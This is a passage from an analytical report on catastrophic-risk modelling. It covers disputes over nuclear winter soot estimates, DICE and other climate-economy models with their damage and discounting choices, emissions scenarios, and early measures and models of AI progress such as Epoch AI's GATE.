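These studies start with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists at two American nuclear weapons laboratories instead simulated the fires to find out how high the soot would rise. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos published *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* in 2018, and Wagman and colleagues at Livermore published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* in 2020. The table's cooling figure for the Livermore study comes from a summary by ZME Science.

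| Study | War | Starting amount | Soot in the stratosphere | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg of soot | Most of it, lifted by sunlight | Significant, for years |
| Coupe and colleagues | Full US–Russian war | 150 Tg of soot | Most of it, by assumption | On the scale of an ice age, greatest after 2–3 years |
| Reisner and colleagues | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 3.7 Tg of soot | Very little | Much smaller, and detectable for 5 years at most |
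| Wagman and colleagues, light fuel | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 10 kg of fuel per m² | None that lasts | No global effect |
| Wagman and colleagues, heavy fuel | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 160 kg of fuel per m² | Enough to dim sunlight for about 4 years | 1–1.5 °C |

The Los Alamos group also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. This shows that the two sides disagree mainly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces their opposite conclusions to the soot each group started with and the kind of fire it assumed.

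Height matters so much because soot near the ground is common and does not cause a nuclear winter. The National Academies committee cites estimates that wildfires and farm fires emit roughly 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of it every year. In the stratosphere, each teragram of soot remaining in the second year after a war would cut the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. Models agree closely on this figure for amounts up to about 5 Tg.

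Models differ more in how long the soot would stay in the stratosphere. According to National Academies figures, the same 5 Tg of soot would fall to 37 percent of its initial amount in two or three years in the Livermore model, but in about eight years in the model used by Mills and colleagues. After five years, about 14 percent of the soot would remain if that decline took two and a half years, and 54 percent if it took eight. This difference could determine whether a famine lasts for two harvests or six.

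### Fuel, firestorms and rain

A city with more fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and every kilogram of burned fuel gives off 20 grams of soot. The fires would emit about 0.26 Tg of soot with Livermore's light fuel load and 4.2 Tg, 16 times as much, with the heavy load. If the fires lasted equally long, those with the heavy load would also be 16 times as powerful, and their plumes would rise twice as high by the fourth-root formula. In many places, the extra height would let smoke stay in the atmosphere for years instead of being removed by rain within days.

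The similar soot totals in the table, 5 and 3.7 Tg, are misleading because they correspond to very different amounts of burned fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the rate Toon and colleagues used in 2019, 5 Tg of soot would require 250 Tg of fuel. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the fuel turned into soot, which the National Academies committee treats as 1,000 grams per kilogram. At that rate, 3.7 Tg of soot requires only about 3.7 Tg of fuel. The fires in the Los Alamos study were small but produced far too much soot for their size. The committee notes that with soot rates measured in real fires, they would have had a negligible effect on the climate.

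The rate of 20 grams per kilogram is high compared with measured rates of about 8 for burning buildings and 0.5 for forests. Burning oil emits far more, with estimates of 39 and 53 grams per kilogram for fires on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill. A district full of oil tanks might therefore exceed 20 even if a residential one fell well short.

Robock's group expects most of the soot to come from *firestorms*, in which many fires merge, draw in wind from every side and send up a single column of smoke. The usual rule is that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings burning at once, an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. The fuel threshold is imprecise because it comes from an estimate of 39 kilograms for Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, so a city with somewhat less fuel might have one too. Hamburg,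 which had a firestorm in 1943, held about 156 kilograms per square metre.

A detailed inventory of American cities found 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, well below the threshold, though city centres hold more. There is less evidence for India, where a survey of 35 residential buildings in Kanpur in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. A district where four-storey buildings like these covered 40 percent of the ground would hold 48 kilograms per square metre of land, while one where two-storey buildings covered 30 percent would hold only 18. Two neighbourhoods of the same city could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and collapsed concrete might bury part of the fuel in either.

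The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these criteria. Most studies assume that every bomb starts a firestorm, which the committee considers unlikely. Fires could still be harmful without becoming firestorms, because wildfires with a moving front have also sent smoke directly into the stratosphere.

Water also makes the amount harder to estimate, because it can both lift soot and remove it. When vapour in a plume condenses into cloud, it releases heat, which can raise the smoke by several kilometres, according to the National Academies. The same cloud may then rain the soot out. Fresh soot repels water, but other substances in the smoke coat it over the next day or so, and it then enters cloud droplets more easily. Nobody has measured how well rain removes soot from fires started by a nuclear explosion.

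### The exchange between Los Alamos and Rutgers

In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment arguing that the Los Alamos study had modelled the wrong kind of fire. They objected that Los Alamos had simulated a suburb with too little fuel, in too strong a wind, and had stopped the fire after 40 minutes. The simulated air was also dry, so no cloud could form and add its heat to the plume.

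Reisner and colleagues answered each point in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They pointed out that their wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the limit for a firestorm, which seems to answer the objection about wind. They agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete. They also ran new simulations with more fuel, in one case more than 700 kilograms per square metre, and still found that little soot rose high.

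They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot capable of reaching the upper atmosphere is released early. This is less convincing, because the Hamburg fire was most intense two to three hours after the bombing, and Hiroshima followed a similar course. A fire with little fuel might well be past its peak after 40 minutes, so the argument again depends on how much fuel the city holds.

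Reisner and colleagues conceded that the question of dry air needed more research. This uncertainty also weakens their new simulations, because fires with plenty of fuel are the most likely to produce plumes that form deep clouds.

The Livermore study, published a year later, did include moisture, and its results partly support each side. It found no global cooling with 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, much as Los Alamos had, but with 160 kilograms, about as much as in wartime Hamburg, soot reached the stratosphere and the planet cooled. That cooling required 100 such fires at once, and most estimates for modern cities lie between the two fuel loads. A good survey of the fuel in Karachi and Delhi would probably do more to settle the dispute than another climate model.

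### The National Academies review

The National Academies committee published its review in June 2025, after two phases of work. In the first phase, it used classified information to evaluate computer models of the particles that nuclear explosions and their fires would emit. In the second phase, which was public, it reviewed the full chain except for radioactive fallout.

According to the National Academies summary, the committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect its four war scenarios to particular outcomes. It therefore did not estimate how much a regional war with 150 warheads would cool the planet. The scenarios are still useful because they assume that countries fire about half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed they fire all of them.

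The National Academies committee judged overall that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand fires much less well. Its main proposal, in the report's final chapter, is a series of model intercomparisons. Specialists in urban fuel would give a range of values to fire modellers, who would give a range of emissions and plume heights to climate modellers, and so on.

Applying the committee's advice to this dispute would mean that Los Alamos and Livermore simulate the same district with the same fuel, wind and humidity. If their plumes rose to similar heights, the choice of inputs would explain most of the disagreement. The committee also wants modellers to test their plumes against wildfire clouds, and asks the government to map the fuel in cities. It declined to prioritise its many recommendations.

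### Weapons laboratories and universities

Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons question this. Ross thinks the laboratories have a motive, because they benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike open as an option. Planning for one makes little sense if even a successful strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Ross also criticises the laboratories for not working with the civilian scientists. According to Robock's group, outsiders cannot easily obtain Los Alamos's data and code, so they cannot reproduce its calculations.

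The last complaint is serious regardless of anyone's motives. The division is less clear than Ross suggests. MacCracken made his early calculations of severe cooling at Livermore, and in 1986 researchers at Los Alamos used a model to show how sunlight could lift smoke too high for rain to remove. Robock's group now relies on that mechanism. In 2020 Livermore researchers again found global cooling when they assumed enough fuel. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, also paid for the National Academies study, which did not dismiss the danger.

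Scientists on the other side have commitments too. Robock campaigns for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Sagan used nuclear winter to argue for deep cuts in arsenals. Affiliation may help to explain why one group chose a light fuel load and another a heavy one, but only measurements of how much fuel a city contains and how much soot it gives off can show which choice was better. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate and that many of the uncertainties are real.

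The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to have an international panel study the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and global scale. Ross reports that the study, the UN's first on the subject since 1988, is due to be published in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for it, and the United States abstained. An international panel may more easily persuade people who distrust both the weapons laboratories and their critics, but it will need better data on urban fuel and soot to narrow the range of estimates.

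## How climate models were joined to economics and policy scenarios

Climate models project temperatures, but a government deciding how heavily to tax coal also needs to know how much harm the warming would do and what it would cost to prevent. Economists calculate this with *integrated assessment models*, which join the economy, the climate and the resulting damage in one set of equations. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing in 1989. GATE, a model of AI and the economy that the next section examines, follows the same pattern. The IPCC has instead relied mostly on emissions scenarios without probabilities.

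### How DICE arrives at a carbon price

DICE works through the same sequence for every five-year period. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. It first calculates the output of the world economy from technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Population and technology follow paths that the modellers set in advance. The next equation turns output into emissions,

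E = σ × Y × (1 − μ),

where σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output and μ is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents. Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, gives world output in 2015 as $105 trillion and σ as 0.35 kilograms per dollar, which comes to about 37 billion tonnes before any cuts.

A simple carbon cycle model then calculates how much of the gas stays in the air. The share grows as the oceans and forests fill up. In the detailed carbon models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30 percent of a release of 100 billion tons of carbon remains in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tons. The concentration determines the radiative forcing, which determines the temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus chose the numbers in these equations so that doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the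 planet by 3 °C, the IPCC's best estimate.

Warming reduces output. The *damage function* gives the fraction lost as

Ω = ψT²,

where T is the warming since 1765 and ψ is a constant. Cutting emissions also costs output. In DICE, eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost 11 percent of world output. The cost rises with μ to the power of 2.6, so halving emissions would have cost only 1.8 percent.

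Finally, the model searches for the path of emissions cuts and saving that gives the highest total welfare, counting later generations at a discount. On that path, preventing one more tonne of emissions costs as much as the damage it avoids, and this cost is the carbon price. DICE assumes that by 2050 some technology could replace the last fossil fuels at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The price that year is therefore

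price = $515 × μ^1.6.

The best path prevents 39 percent of emissions in 2050, which gives a price of about $115.

| Policy in DICE | Carbon price in 2050 | Warming by 2100 | Output lost to warming in 2100 | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | about $12 | 3.6 °C | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | $63 | about 3 °C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Highest welfare | $115 | 2.6 °C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
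| Limit of 2 °C | $200 | 2 °C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

DICE's results are stronger evidence against current policy than for any particular replacement. Choosing the 2 °C limit over the supposed optimum costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2 percent of the value of all future consumption, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. No realistic path in the model met a 1.5 °C limit, because emissions would have had to fall almost to zero within five years.

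People in these modelled futures are much richer than today. In the 2016 version of DICE, income per person grows about fivefold between 2015 and 2100, and more than 4 °C of warming reduces it by only about 4 percent. Climate damage lowers each year's output but does not slow technological progress, so moderate warming cannot cause a collapse in the model.

### Where the damage figures come from

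In the 2016 version, ψ was 0.00236, so warming of 3 °C cost 0.00236 × 3², or 2.1 percent of output, and 6 °C cost 8.5 percent. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, explain where such figures come from. They went through nearly 1,700 abstracts from a database of economics papers and found 24 papers that seemed to address global damage, of which only 11 gave enough information to use. They added studies from an earlier survey by the economist Richard Tol. The IPCC had printed a table nearly identical to Tol's, but Nordhaus and Moffat found many errors in his survey.

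This left 36 estimates from 27 studies. A curve fitted to them gave a loss of 1.63 percent of income at 3 °C of warming. Nordhaus and Moffat then raised this by a quarter to account for kinds of damage the studies had left out, giving 2.04 percent, plus or minus 2.21 percentage points.

*The mortality cost of carbon* reports that some of the studies behind the 2016 curve included, to a limited extent, deaths caused by climate change, while others included none. Most of the studies had little influence on the curve because later work had superseded them or their methods were poor.

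Barrage and Nordhaus raised the loss at 3 °C to 3.1 percent. Published damage studies account for 1.6 points of this. Nearly half comes from a single study and the modellers' own judgement. The study, which covers tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly), accounts for 1 point, and the modellers added the other 0.5 as an allowance for whatever is still missing.

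*Few and not so far between*, a rival survey by Howard and Sterner, found that counting the same estimate more than once had made the curve too flat. Barrage and Nordhaus took 9 percent at 3 °C from that survey as a reasonable middle value and used it in an alternative run. The table extends all three curves using the T² formula.

| Damage function | 3 °C | 4 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 8.5% |
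| DICE, 2023 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Howard and Sterner, as used in DICE | 9% | 16% | 36% |

The last column is little more than arithmetic. In a working paper on the same model, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the damage function for large temperature increases, because they had calibrated it only for 1 to 4 °C. Other economists have proposed much steeper curves, in which half of world output is lost at 6 °C or even 4 °C. Nobody has observed a modern economy in a world that warm, so economists cannot use data to rule these curves out.

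Steeper damage curves raised the optimal carbon price in the simulations in *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, but usually by less than changes in how the damage fell on rich and poor. This is presumably because a sensible policy already avoids most of the temperatures at which steeper and shallower curves differ.

### Discounting, and why Nordhaus and Stern disagreed

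Carbon dioxide emitted today does harm for centuries, so the model needs a rule for how much a loss in the distant future matters now. Economists usually write the discount rate as

r = ρ + φ × g.

Here ρ is a discount on the welfare of later generations simply because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and φ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the 2016 version of DICE, ρ was 1.5 percent a year and φ was 1.45. With growth of 1.9 percent a year, these values give a discount rate of about 4.25 percent.

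Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1 percent and φ at 1. With the same growth, the rate would be 2 percent. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $16 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

*Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) compared Nordhaus's and Stern's discounting in the same model. The *social cost of carbon* is the total harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. For 2015, it was $31 with Nordhaus's discounting and $197 with Stern's. The physics was the same in both cases, so the sixfold gap came from the discounting. Nordhaus accordingly recommended a carbon price that starts low and rises over time, while Stern recommended deep cuts right away.

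Stern thought it indefensible to give people's welfare less weight because they were born later, and included the 0.1 percent only because humanity might not survive. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns that investors actually earn. If other investments earn more than emissions cuts do, society could make its descendants richer by making those investments instead. This argument is good as long as someone actually invests the money and passes it on.

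Market returns don't settle the discount rate either, because safe investments earn much less than risky ones. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a safe return of 2 percent and add half of a 5 percent risk premium, which gives 4.5 percent in the near term. The half is their estimate of how much the payoff from cutting emissions rises and falls with the rest of the economy, and they admit that the evidence for it is thin. Their social cost of carbon for 2020 is $66 under current policy, but it would be $32 at a constant rate of 5 percent, $176 at 2 percent and $485 at 1 percent. At a 2 percent rate, limiting warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test.

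### The dismal theorem

DICE normally uses one best estimate for each input. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this omits the possibilities that matter most. His "dismal theorem" assumes that each further loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, and that the probability of a disaster shrinks only slowly as the disaster gets worse, which economists call a fat-tailed distribution. His main example was the long upper tail of climate sensitivity.

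In a simplified example, losing 90 percent of all consumption counts as 10 units of harm, losing 99 percent as 100 units, and losing 99.9 percent as 1,000. If the probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, each disaster adds 0.01 to the expected harm. If this pattern continues through ever worse disasters, the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would level off at about 0.011.

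Weitzman derived the fat tail from scientists' limited knowledge. With few observations, they have to estimate both the most likely climate sensitivity and how far the true value might be from it, and uncertainty about that distance makes extreme values more probable. A modeller can get a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap, and the climate data don't determine where to set it. In the example, the answer is 0.03 if the modeller stops after three disasters and 0.06 after six.

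Nordhaus answered that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the same reasoning implies that people should give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike. Nordhaus also ran DICE with extreme inputs and found that an economic catastrophe required a combination of high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure of policy, since governments that saw the planet warming unusually fast could still change course.

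Nordhaus is right that an infinite sum is useless for making decisions. Two dangers that both have infinite expected harm cannot be ranked, so spending on either looks equally justified. His reassurance from DICE is less convincing because it depends on how the model behaves at temperatures nobody has calibrated it for. It also depends on governments responding in time, although the oceans delay much of the warming until long after the emissions that cause it.

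### Pindyck's charge

In 2013, Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked integrated assessment models more broadly. He called them "close to useless" for policy, chiefly because their damage functions had no basis in theory or data. No economic theory implies that losses should rise with the square of the temperature. The discount rate is also arbitrary, so a modeller can obtain almost any social cost of carbon and present it with unjustified precision. Pindyck preferred to estimate plausible probabilities and costs of a catastrophic outcome directly, much as analysts had to do for nuclear war during the Cold War.

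Defenders of these models usually say that a model makes arguments more precise. Barrage and Nordhaus write that models are not meant to replicate the world exactly, and that a simple one can show the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly than a detailed one. Anyone who wants a different carbon price has to say which equation is wrong and by how much. For example, Nordhaus's test of Stern's discounting turned a general dispute about urgency into a disagreement over two numbers. An expert who names a figure for the cost of catastrophe without a model is also using a damage function, but nobody else can inspect it.

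Comparing models can also show where they disagree. For a US government review in 2013, three models were run with the same economic growth, population, emissions and range of climate sensitivity. At a discount rate of 3 percent, their estimates of the social cost of carbon in 2020 were $22, $40 and $74. The differences must have come from the parts of the models that were not standardized, mainly the damage functions and the simplified climate equations.

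Barrage and Nordhaus find that newer estimates of the social cost of CO2 are quite close when they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* suggests something similar. Its model, GIVE, calculates damage separately for four sectors, and replacing these calculations with either of two global curves changed the average estimate by between −18 and +11 percent. However, the models draw on overlapping studies of damage and may share their omissions, so this agreement supports the estimates less than it appears to.

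DICE's history gives some support to Pindyck. Nordhaus reran the 1992 version and compared its projections for 2015 with what happened. The model projected carbon dioxide at 399 parts per million, and the actual figure was 400. The close match was partly luck, because the model had projected too much warming and too many emissions. It underestimated world output by about a quarter and implied a social cost of carbon of less than $5, compared with $31 in the later model. Nordhaus concluded that the economic projections are the least precise part of such models.

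Pindyck was largely right about the numbers, but "useless" goes too far, because DICE can show how much a conclusion depends on a disputed input. A government that copies DICE's carbon price into law without examining the damage coefficient ψ and the discount rate is relying on the model to settle those inputs, which it cannot do.

### The retracted estimate

Some economists have tried to base damage functions on better evidence by studying how local economies respond to unusual heat and rain. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published a study of this kind in *Nature*, which implied that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Their method let the effects of a hot year persist for some time, so losses built up, whereas DICE subtracts each year's losses from that year's output alone.

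According to Retraction Watch (2025), one group of critics later pointed out that the analysis implied a 62 percent reduction in world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier estimates. They traced the excess to faulty data from Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the result was consistent with the earlier estimates. Pielke (2025), in the hostile commentary *Too Big to Fail*, says that correcting the data also left the damage statistically indistinguishable from zero throughout the century.

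In a second criticism, Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had understated its uncertainty by neglecting how closely the economies of different regions move together. If twenty provinces share one recession, they count as closer to one observation than to twenty.

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. Their revised analysis, which they planned to submit for review, put the loss of income after 26 years at 17 percent instead of 19, with a wider range. Schötz maintained that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions with linked economies.

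By then the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the estimate into its long-term scenarios. The network told users to take the retraction into account, repeated that its scenarios "are not forecasts", and promised a new method by the end of 2026 (NGFS, 2025).

The mistake was ordinary, and outsiders found it because they could check the data. It is more worrying that data from a single small economy could triple a projection for the whole world. Sherwood and colleagues tested their estimate of climate sensitivity more severely, by dropping entire lines of evidence rather than one country's data, and the range barely changed.

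The problem may extend beyond one study. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, repeated several prominent analyses and found the results often fragile. Heat affects each region differently, and the effect changes as people grow richer and adapt. There are too few data to estimate all this variation, so economists have to assume that some of it does not exist. A few economic disasters or miracles can then dominate the result. Curtin and Burgess recommend using such estimates cautiously, but do not deny that emissions do harm or that cutting them can be worthwhile.

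The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends relying on a pool of damage projections instead of any single study. Pooling would have limited the harm from the Uzbek data, but it would help less with gaps that many studies share. For instance, one common method leaves out deaths and rising seas, and another leaves out wildfire smoke and slower economic growth.

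### Emissions with and without probabilities

Whatever damage function it uses, a projection also needs an estimate of future emissions, which depend on human choices. In 1983 Nordhaus and Gary Yohe tried to attach probabilities to future emissions in *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*. They complained that officials could never learn from a scenario study whether its high case was "1 in 10, 1 in 100, or what?" They expected endless arguments about which path to take seriously if studies didn't include such odds.

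Nordhaus and Yohe's model had ten uncertain inputs, including population growth, productivity and the cost of extracting fossil fuels. Each could be high, medium or low, which made 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. They ran a random sample of up to 1,000. They took the ranges mostly from disagreements in published studies, and widened some by almost half because experts tend to cluster too closely around the current consensus.

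They estimated a 1 in 20 chance that carbon dioxide would reach 600 parts per million, roughly double its natural level, before 2035, and a 1 in 4 chance before 2050. The middle run reached it in 2065. They stressed that these odds reflected judgement. The same is true of the expert surveys of AI risk described earlier. They found that the most important source of uncertainty was how easily the economy could replace fossil fuels with other energy, which earlier projections had largely neglected. The total amount of fossil fuel in the ground hardly mattered.

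The IPCC did not adopt this approach. Its reports have used a succession of scenario families instead.

| Family | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | "Business as usual" and three cases with emissions controls |
| IS92 | 1992 | Six scenarios |
| SRES | 2000 | Forty scenarios in four families, without new climate policies |
| RCPs | 2011 | Four pathways, named after their forcing in 2100 |
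| SSPs | 2017 | Five accounts of social change, combined with levels of forcing |

The SRES team deliberately gave no probabilities for its scenarios. Stephen Schneider, who had helped to revise the estimates of nuclear winter, objected in 2001 that officials would then guess the odds themselves, knowing less than the specialists did. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, of the SRES team, replied that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observation, and that no comparable observations exist for the politics and technology of the next hundred years. Emissions also depend on climate policy, which the reports are meant to inform, so a forecast that governments will fail to cut emissions could discourage them from trying.

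Schneider's prediction about users came true with the highest pathway, RCP8.5, in which the forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Its designers chose it to represent the high end of published projections without climate policy. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which readers naturally took to mean the expected future. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters called that label misleading, partly because the pathway required coal use to increase roughly fivefold by the end of the century.

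Another group replied the same year that RCP8.5 had tracked cumulative emissions up to then better than the other pathways had. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways start close together and separate later. Nordhaus and Yohe had already found that the inertia of the economy and the carbon cycle makes the first few decades look deceptively certain. Their largest source of uncertainty was the replacement of fossil fuels, which has since become much cheaper.

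An unlikely emissions path does not make severe warming equally unlikely. Kemp, Xu and colleagues note in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that the hottest quarter of models under a medium-high scenario produce substantially more warming than the coolest quarter under the highest one. RCP8.5 can therefore still be useful for studying a very hot world, provided nobody presents its results as a forecast. According to Pielke, the projections that Kotz and colleagues later retracted also used RCP8.5.

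The latest scenarios, for the seventh round of the model comparison project, have more clearly defined purposes. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) sets out a high group for exploring extreme risks, a medium group based on current policy, and a low group in line with international agreements. Readers who want a scenario close to the present course can now start with the medium group, though the scenarios still come without probabilities.

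Most of the scenarios will also specify emissions instead of concentrations, where modelling groups can manage it. Each climate model will then calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the results will reflect uncertainty about the carbon cycle. Some simulations will continue to the year 2500, to show which changes can be reversed.

### Climate Endgame

Kemp and colleagues argue that even climate science has neglected catastrophe. They cite the IPCC's observation that few studies have quantified the total damage from warming of 3 °C or more. They also cite analyses which found that IPCC reports discuss such temperatures less than their likelihood warrants. The Paris targets have drawn research towards 1.5 and 2 °C. Scientists also dislike sounding alarmist, and reports that need consensus tend to favour cautious statements.

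Their central concern is how one failure can lead to another. A cyclone that knocks out the electricity supply leaves people without cooling in the next heatwave. The yearly chance that the four largest maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their production rises from 7 percent at 2 °C of warming to 86 percent at 4 °C. Governments might respond by banning food exports, which would spread the shortage to countries with good harvests. DICE treats the world as a single economy with one kind of good, so it cannot represent any of this.

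Integrated assessment models can include some tipping points, but their results vary widely. Kemp and colleagues cite estimates ranging from a 10 percent chance of doubling the social cost of carbon to an eightfold increase in the optimal carbon price.

Kemp and colleagues' evidence for a global catastrophe is suggestive at best. They map the places that would be extremely hot by about 2070 under a medium-high scenario, where around 2 billion people might live, and find that many are in politically fragile states. But the fragility scores date from 2021, and they acknowledge that the scores are a rough proxy. The overlap also doesn't show that heat would make those states collapse. They hope that knowing the worst cases would spur governments to act, as they believe research on nuclear winter did in 1983, although Scouras and colleagues found no definite evidence that this research changed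 either superpower's policy.

Kemp and colleagues call for an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Researchers would agree on a set of standard catastrophic scenarios and run them through complex models, such as those that economists built to understand the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The models might show where food or fuel would run short and which governments would close their borders to trade. Expert elicitation would help trace how one crisis causes another. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They expect the models to give only a rough guide to that probability, because nobody has a tested equation for how a failed harvest causes a government to collapse.

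## Models of AI progress and its effect on the economy

Unlike climate modellers, who can start from measurements of the carbon dioxide in the air, researchers who model AI progress first have to decide what to measure. They then try to link money and computing power to what AI systems can do, and sometimes to economic growth.

### What researchers can measure

AI's inputs are easier to measure than its outputs. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Epoch AI about its model of AI and the economy, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10^25 calculations and spending on AI computing in 2024 at roughly $200 billion. In separate work, Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year as the year before, and that better algorithms reduce the calculations needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's number (range: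 a half to a sixth).

Training runs are also getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, but this trend has a limit because a run that lasts too long will produce a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months and expects developers to reach it around May 2027, though it could take until September 2029.

Modellers usually multiply the number of calculations by the gain from better algorithms and call the result *effective compute*. This is the closest thing in AI to a carbon dioxide concentration. Its serious flaw is that modellers must decide which models are equally capable before they can measure the gain from algorithms, so this measure of the cause already contains a measure of the effect. Chemists, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide without knowing how warm the planet is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and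 Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that their own forecasting model has this flaw. They also increasingly doubt that a single number for training determines what a model can do.

The best candidate for an AI equivalent of global temperature is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Lifland and colleagues put it at 161 points in August 2026, rising by about 15 points a year. The index lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. But unlike a degree of warming, which has the same physical effects however it is measured, a point on the index has meaning only in relation to the benchmarks used to calculate it.

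METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic reported that the horizon rose from four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that it now doubles about every four months. Horizons depend heavily on how they are measured. METR's headline figures require a model to succeed half the time, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 1.5 hours for April 2026 required an 80 percent success rate. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes.

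Benchmarks also become less useful as indicators over time. OpenAI built GDPval from realistic tasks in many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts, and it looked like a good early indicator of automation. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts shortly after the benchmark's release, yet in February 2026 Epoch AI still described AI's economic effects as muted. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark needs tidy tasks with answers that a computer can score, and most jobs aren't like that. As a check, one of its researchers asked Claude Code to rebuild the website for the GATE model. Claude Code produced a working site, but its economic forecasts were far from the real model's. Newer AI models may well do better, but measuring the improvement would require another test on real work.

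### One pass through GATE

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025 and calls it an integrated assessment model, the same type as DICE. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on chips and software to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

The loop starts with money. A dollar of hardware initially buys about 10^18 calculations a year. Buying faster costs disproportionately more, because factories take years to build, and 30 percent of the stock wears out each year. Research improves both chips and software, but better chips help only new purchases, while better software helps every chip already running. Effective compute is then

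C = Q × S,

where Q is the number of calculations that the chips can perform in a year and S is the efficiency of the software.

The planner spends part of C on training. More training automates more tasks, and with the default settings the share is roughly

f = 10% + 15% × (log₁₀ of training compute − 30.5),

up to 100 percent at 10^36.5 calculations. Each tenfold increase therefore automates another 15 percent of all tasks. The training figure includes a bonus of up to about 300-fold for letting a finished model calculate for longer.

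The rest of C runs "digital workers". One worker's output takes 10^15 calculations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The 10^28 calculations a year available at the start could therefore replace ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Output is

Y = A × K^0.35 × W^0.65,

where A is other technology, which stays constant, K is capital, and W is the combined work of people and machines. To calculate W, GATE raises the amount of work done on each task to the power of −0.65, averages the results over all tasks, and raises that average to the power of −1/0.65.

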